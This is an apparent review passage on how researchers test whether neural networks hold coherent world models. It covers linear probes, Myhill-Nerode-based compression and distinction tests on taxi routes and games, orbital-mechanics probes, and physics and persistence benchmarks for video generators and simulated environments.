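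The number code represents n by its position in cycles of length T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, using cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). For whole numbers, the cycle of length 2 needs one coordinate and the other five need two each, for a total of 11. The same 28 neurons carry out the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The calculation takes place in this larger code, which someone who found only the two-dimensional circle would have missed.

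It is also uncertain whether the circle is a continuous variable. There are only seven weekdays, and seven isolated points have an intrinsic dimension of zero, however they are arranged. In ordinary text, though, some activations fall between the days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether this is movement around the circle or a shift caused by the context. It takes tens of thousands of excerpts that end in a weekday and replaces that word with each of the seven days, keeping the preceding text unchanged. It argues against a ring. If it is right, a nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension on natural text would mostly measure variation in the context rather than in the day.

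### Quantities nobody thought to probe

A probe tests only for the quantity a researcher chooses. The first Othello-GPT probes were trained to predict disc colours, so researchers took several more months to find the model's linear code for the board. Nanda and colleagues later found that the model also has a linear code for which discs have just flipped, which is not part of the current position. It may encode other quantities that no one has tested for.

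A probe's labels can leave out part of the known state. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used a linear probe that assigns one of 13 labels, such as "white rook" or "blank", to each of a chessboard's 64 squares. Perfect accuracy would not show whether the network tracks which kings have moved. Two games can reach the same arrangement of pieces but differ in whether a player may still castle, so a predictor of legal moves has to distinguish them.

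A quantity must also vary in the data before a probe can find it. In part of the Qwen3.5 study, one label was the same in all the relevant training examples, so no probe could have learned to read it. The number of quantities that probes recover is therefore at best a lower limit on the number a network represents, and it sets no upper limit on the size of the network's latent state.

Researchers can rely less on a list of variables by searching the activations for structure first and interpreting it afterwards. Engels and colleagues did this with 1,000 clusters of features, looking for codes that do not split into separate one-dimensional ones. Someone still has to recognise what such a code represents, which is much easier for the days of the week than for a variable that has no name.

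## Tests of the world model implied by behaviour

Behavioural tests check whether a model's outputs are all consistent with a single world, without reading or changing its activations. Most use worlds whose rules researchers already know, such as street maps, board games and planetary orbits.

### Histories that should be interchangeable

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its tests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about deterministic finite automata. These are worlds with finitely many states, in which each symbol either leads to a definite next state or is illegal. In the smallest automaton for a set of rules, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. This is the merging rule for latent states when the only questions are whether particular continuations are legal.

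For example, suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor and moves left (L) or right (R), and moving into a wall is illegal. The histories RR and RRLR both end in cell 3, so the same moves can follow them. The history R ends in cell 2. Both cells allow L and R, so checking only the next move doesn't distinguish them. Checking two moves does, because LL is legal from cell 3 but not from cell 2.

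A model allows a continuation if it gives every symbol in it a probability above 1%. The compression test takes two histories that end in the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that end in different states, so that some continuations, like LL, are valid after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model allows only after the correct history. Precision is the share of the continuations the model allows after only one history that are in fact valid only after that history.

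A model that always allows both L and R gets a perfect compression score and a distinction recall of zero. A model that allows LL after RR but not after RRLR fails the compression test, because both sequences end in the same cell and the model treats it as two different cells.

Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model's top prediction for the next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that is exactly right about the legal next moves after every history has recovered the whole automaton, but a model that is nearly right may have recovered very little of it. For example, if players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states without keeping any information about the grid.

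### The taxi routes

The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination and directions such as "north" or "east". Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and random routes. The table gives percentages.

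| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | almost 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest, changed lengths | almost 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random | almost 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when the researchers drew a map from the routes produced by the model trained on random routes, they had to include streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Random errors don't explain this, because when they added errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

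The model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, but only 69% of the time when random legal turns replaced 1% of its choices. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports that detours made all the navigation models fail. That is too strong, because the model trained on random routes still produced a valid route 74% of the time when random turns replaced 75% of its choices.

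The low distinction recall of the first two models results partly from their training data. A perfect predictor of shortest routes gives almost no probability to legal but roundabout turns, so the test counts those turns as forbidden. The poor compression score is harder to explain this way, at least for exact shortest routes, because the shortest remaining route from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

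The results for Othello were similar. A model trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly and failed immediately after detours. Vafa's explanation, as MIT reports it, is that random players also make the bad moves that champions avoid, so their games show more of what the rules allow.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models available at the time on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 21%. The other models, from the Llama, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families, scored between 8% and 53%.

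### Chess against an adversary

The 1% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* avoids it by searching for a single legal game in which the model's next move is illegal. An adversary plays white and always chooses the legal move after which the model is most likely to reply with an illegal one.

The paper tested 24 chess transformers with 86 million parameters each. On ordinary test games, those with the most training data predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The adversary still made every model trained on random games play an illegal move in at least 97% of games. Against a model trained to predict the next token of 16 million human games, its success rate was only about 38%, but this rose to 86% when each game began with 60 random legal moves. This model seems to have looked reliable mainly because it steered games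 toward familiar positions.

The benefit of training on random games therefore did not carry over straightforwardly from Othello to chess. More data helped consistently, whether or not the games were random.

### Learning a law from a few examples

Whether a model produces legal moves is a narrow test of its understanding. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead tested which assumptions shape how a trained model learns something new. Their inductive-bias probe fine-tunes the model on small datasets in which the correct output depends only on the state of the world, then examines how the model extrapolates. For example, if the cells of a corridor are randomly labelled 0 or 1, a model that relies on position should give the same label to any two histories that end in the same cell.

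A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). It was then fine-tuned to output the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to both masses and to 1/r², where r is the distance to the star. The model's force predictions were poor, even for our own solar system.

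Researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its outputs, to find out which law it had learned instead of Newton's. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search found Newton's law every time when it used a model that received the true state.

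The results for Othello suggest that these networks extrapolate from which next moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the full board. The boards they produced often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The models also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Models with better inductive-bias scores learned other functions of the board more easily, such as which player had more discs.

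### Replies about orbits

Two papers from early 2026 dispute what the orbit experiment shows. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment but, instead of fine-tuning the network, trained a linear probe on it. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the forces predicted by the probe had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. A linear probe on the raw input reached only 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's processing of the input.

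Fine-tuning weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance but left mass intact. The fine-tuning data included only one star mass, which may have encouraged shortcuts. Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. On simulated supernovae, which the networks predicted badly, a linear probe recovered almost no information about energy, but a fully fine-tuned network reached a correlation of 0.71.

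This is good evidence that a failure after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the information was missing. But it doesn't show that the network had learned Newton's law, because the formula Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe contained a 1/r² term plus another function of distance and mass. A probe on an unchanged network also can't show whether the network relies on the right quantities when it learns a new task, which was the original question.

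*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) changed the training instead. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe on the bins' codes recovered position with an R² of only 0.86. The new models received continuous coordinates, with noise added during training to make them robust to their own errors. The paper then varied how many past positions the models could use.

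| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given two positions, the model encoded the force in Newton's law. Given 100, it encoded the ellipse Kepler used to describe orbits and predicted more accurately, because a long history averages out noise.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues treat these as two different world models, but they may contain the same information. Every star in their data pulls equally hard, so a planet's state can be described by four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. It can also be described by the size, elongation and orientation of its elliptical orbit and its place along that orbit. If all planets orbit in the same direction, either set of four numbers determines the other. The probes therefore show which quantities are easy to read out, but not that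 one model's state is larger or contains more information.

The two descriptions would differ if another force acted on the planet, since the ellipse would no longer stay fixed. The researchers expect the Newtonian model to generalise better in such cases, but their evidence comes from probes, not from new tasks. Their solution also assumes that all the stars pull equally. If the star's mass can vary, as in the original training data, the model needs at least three positions, rather than two, to determine how strongly the star attracts the planet.

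### Physical laws in generated video

Video generators can produce videos that look right but break simple physical laws. In *Principia*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) test for this by comparing pairs of objects, so they don't need to know a video's scale or frame rate. If one ball falls from four times the height of another, it must take twice as long to land, whatever the strength of gravity. A generator could therefore pass with the wrong strength of gravity, as long as it applied the same gravity to both balls.

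Each law says that two measured quantities, F₁ and F₂, should be equal, and the score is

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|).

If two blocks of different mass slide down identical slopes in 2 and 3 seconds, when they should take equal time, the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. For momentum and projectiles, the score is instead the share of scenes in which the correct object travels farther. The benchmark has 529 scenes and eight kinds of motion, including these:

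| Generator | Sliding | Falling | Momentum | All eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan2.2 (14B) | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Omni | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Wan2.2 (5B) | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Cosmos-2.5 (14B) | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Cosmos-2.5 (2B) | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

All six models scored about 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that larger networks are not more consistent, but in their own results the larger Wan model scored twice as high as the smaller one overall and did better on seven of the eight kinds of motion. Some of the failures may have occurred because the researchers removed the pendulums' strings and the release mechanisms from the starting images.

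### Scenes that should still be there

In a coherent world, things also have to persist while they are out of view. The simplest test is to move the camera away and bring it back. *Learning to Retrieve* (2026) takes real videos of static scenes and makes the camera retrace its path, so every generated frame can be compared with a real one. The camera then moves on for another 32 steps, to detect models that simply stop at the starting view.

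*MemoBench* (2026) uses 360 clips to test whether models preserve objects that leave the view and return. No model scored above 0.6 for making the object reappear. Some models without camera control got high consistency scores by hardly moving the camera, so a persistence test must also check that the model carried out the movement. Following the camera path did not ensure that a model preserved the objects.

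When the camera returns to an earlier view, a model can generate that view wrongly in several ways. *R2M-Bench* (2026) scores appearance, objects, geometry and the identity of the place separately, because a model may generate a convincing street that is not the original one. *WorldMemBench* (2026) compared each return to the same view with the original image and found that quality kept falling over repeated visits.

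Returning to exactly the same view is a weak test of what a model represents, because a system that stores old frames can copy one. *SceneMemBench* (2026) therefore also tests whether models can generate known parts of a scene from new viewpoints, which requires some information about the scene's layout. It runs models both from real past frames and from frames they generated themselves. Comparing the results helps separate a failure to use the past frames from errors that accumulated during generation.

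Some failures come from a model's design, and training cannot fix them. The "stateless" generators of Wang and colleagues keep only a fixed window of recent frames, so they cannot bring back an object that has been out of view for longer than the window. Keeping more frames, or a compact state that the model updates, removes that limit.

### Language models as simulated environments

Developers increasingly use language models to simulate the software or text worlds in which they train agents. When an agent issues a command, the model predicts what the environment would return. In *From Word to World* (2025), fine-tuned open models predicted the next state with 99% accuracy in ALFWorld, a text world of household tasks, and 98% in SciWorld, which covers school science experiments. On StableToolBench, where agents call many different software tools, the models' F1 score, which combines precision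 and recall, was only 49%.

High accuracy on single steps may not be enough. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of 50 correct steps in a row is about 61%. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which compares predictions with real outputs in seven domains, points out that an error in the first turn affects everything that follows.

Replaying the actions an agent chose in the simulator in the real environment is therefore a better test of coherence. The consistency ratio in *From Word to World* is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agent's normal success rate in the real environment. If an agent normally solves 60% of its tasks, and the replayed actions solve 54%, the ratio is 0.9. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, reports that this ratio stays high in structured environments but drops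 in open-ended ones unless something anchors the simulation to reality.

A simulator can also return the right message without changing the state. For example, it may report deleting a file, then list that file a few turns later. *GlobeBench* (2026) notes that *EnvSimBench* (2026) scores the returned text and the change of state separately, which can reveal this problem.

*EnvSimBench* attributes such failures to a fundamental tension between generating text and following deterministic rules. The near-perfect results in ALFWorld and SciWorld make that doubtful, at least for small worlds with regular rules. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the language model a written record of the environment's rules and a state that it carries from turn to turn. Across nine environments, this improved predictions over ordinary prompting on all five quality measures. Some of the incoherence may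 therefore arise because the model has no reliable place to store the state.

### Readable states and incoherent worlds

A probe of the taxi model trained on random routes found the current intersection 99% of the time, but the model failed the compression test for half the states. These results are compatible because a probe can identify the intersection from only some directions in the activations, while the rest may still encode how the taxi got there. The compression test requires that none of this leftover information changes the model's predictions. Finding the state with a probe is closer to passing the distinction test, where this model was almost perfect.

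A model may also represent the state correctly but not use that representation. In the chess experiments, a probe decoded the board from the last layer while another adversary tried to make the decoding wrong. For models with large training sets, between 81% and 98% of the illegal moves they made in these games were also illegal on the decoded board. Their activations therefore contained enough information to rule out most of their illegal moves.

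*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* concludes that the decoded boards have little causal role in most of the models. It also finds that the changes to the last layer that would improve the decoded board are almost at right angles to those that would improve the move. Unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions are usually almost at right angles, so this second finding is weaker evidence than it seems. The network may also use the board in earlier layers, as interventions on Othello-GPT suggest, and then choose the move partly by other means.

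Even if a probe reads the present state accurately, the model may update that state incorrectly. If the model relies on local rules, as Othello-GPT seems to, an adversary can look for positions that those rules don't cover. Many of the chess models also became unreliable once games passed 150 moves, the length of the longest training games, although the rules of chess stay the same. Probes trained and tested on ordinary games would miss both problems.

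### How much coherence to ask for

Requiring coherence everywhere can be unfair. Nayebi's work on capable agents showed that a competent agent need not distinguish states that its goals never test. A route planner for drivers who never leave the shortest route could work without a coherent map of the other streets.

But real drivers miss turns, and a model's errors can take it somewhere unfamiliar. The reasonable standard is coherence over all the histories that may arise in use, including those that follow the model's mistakes. By this standard, the detour test is a fair test of a navigation system. Chess positions that arise only against an adversary matter less for a program that plays ordinary opponents, but they matter a great deal if someone may try to exploit the program.

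The same standard applies to models that recover only enough of an Othello board to find the legal moves. That is enough to predict the next move but not the rest of the game, because two boards with the same legal moves now can allow different moves later.

Failing to merge equivalent histories is often less harmful than merging different ones, because the model's predictions for the equivalent histories may differ only slightly. But it can make the latent state larger than the world requires. For example, the five-cell corridor has five states, but a network that treats RR and RRLR differently uses more than five.
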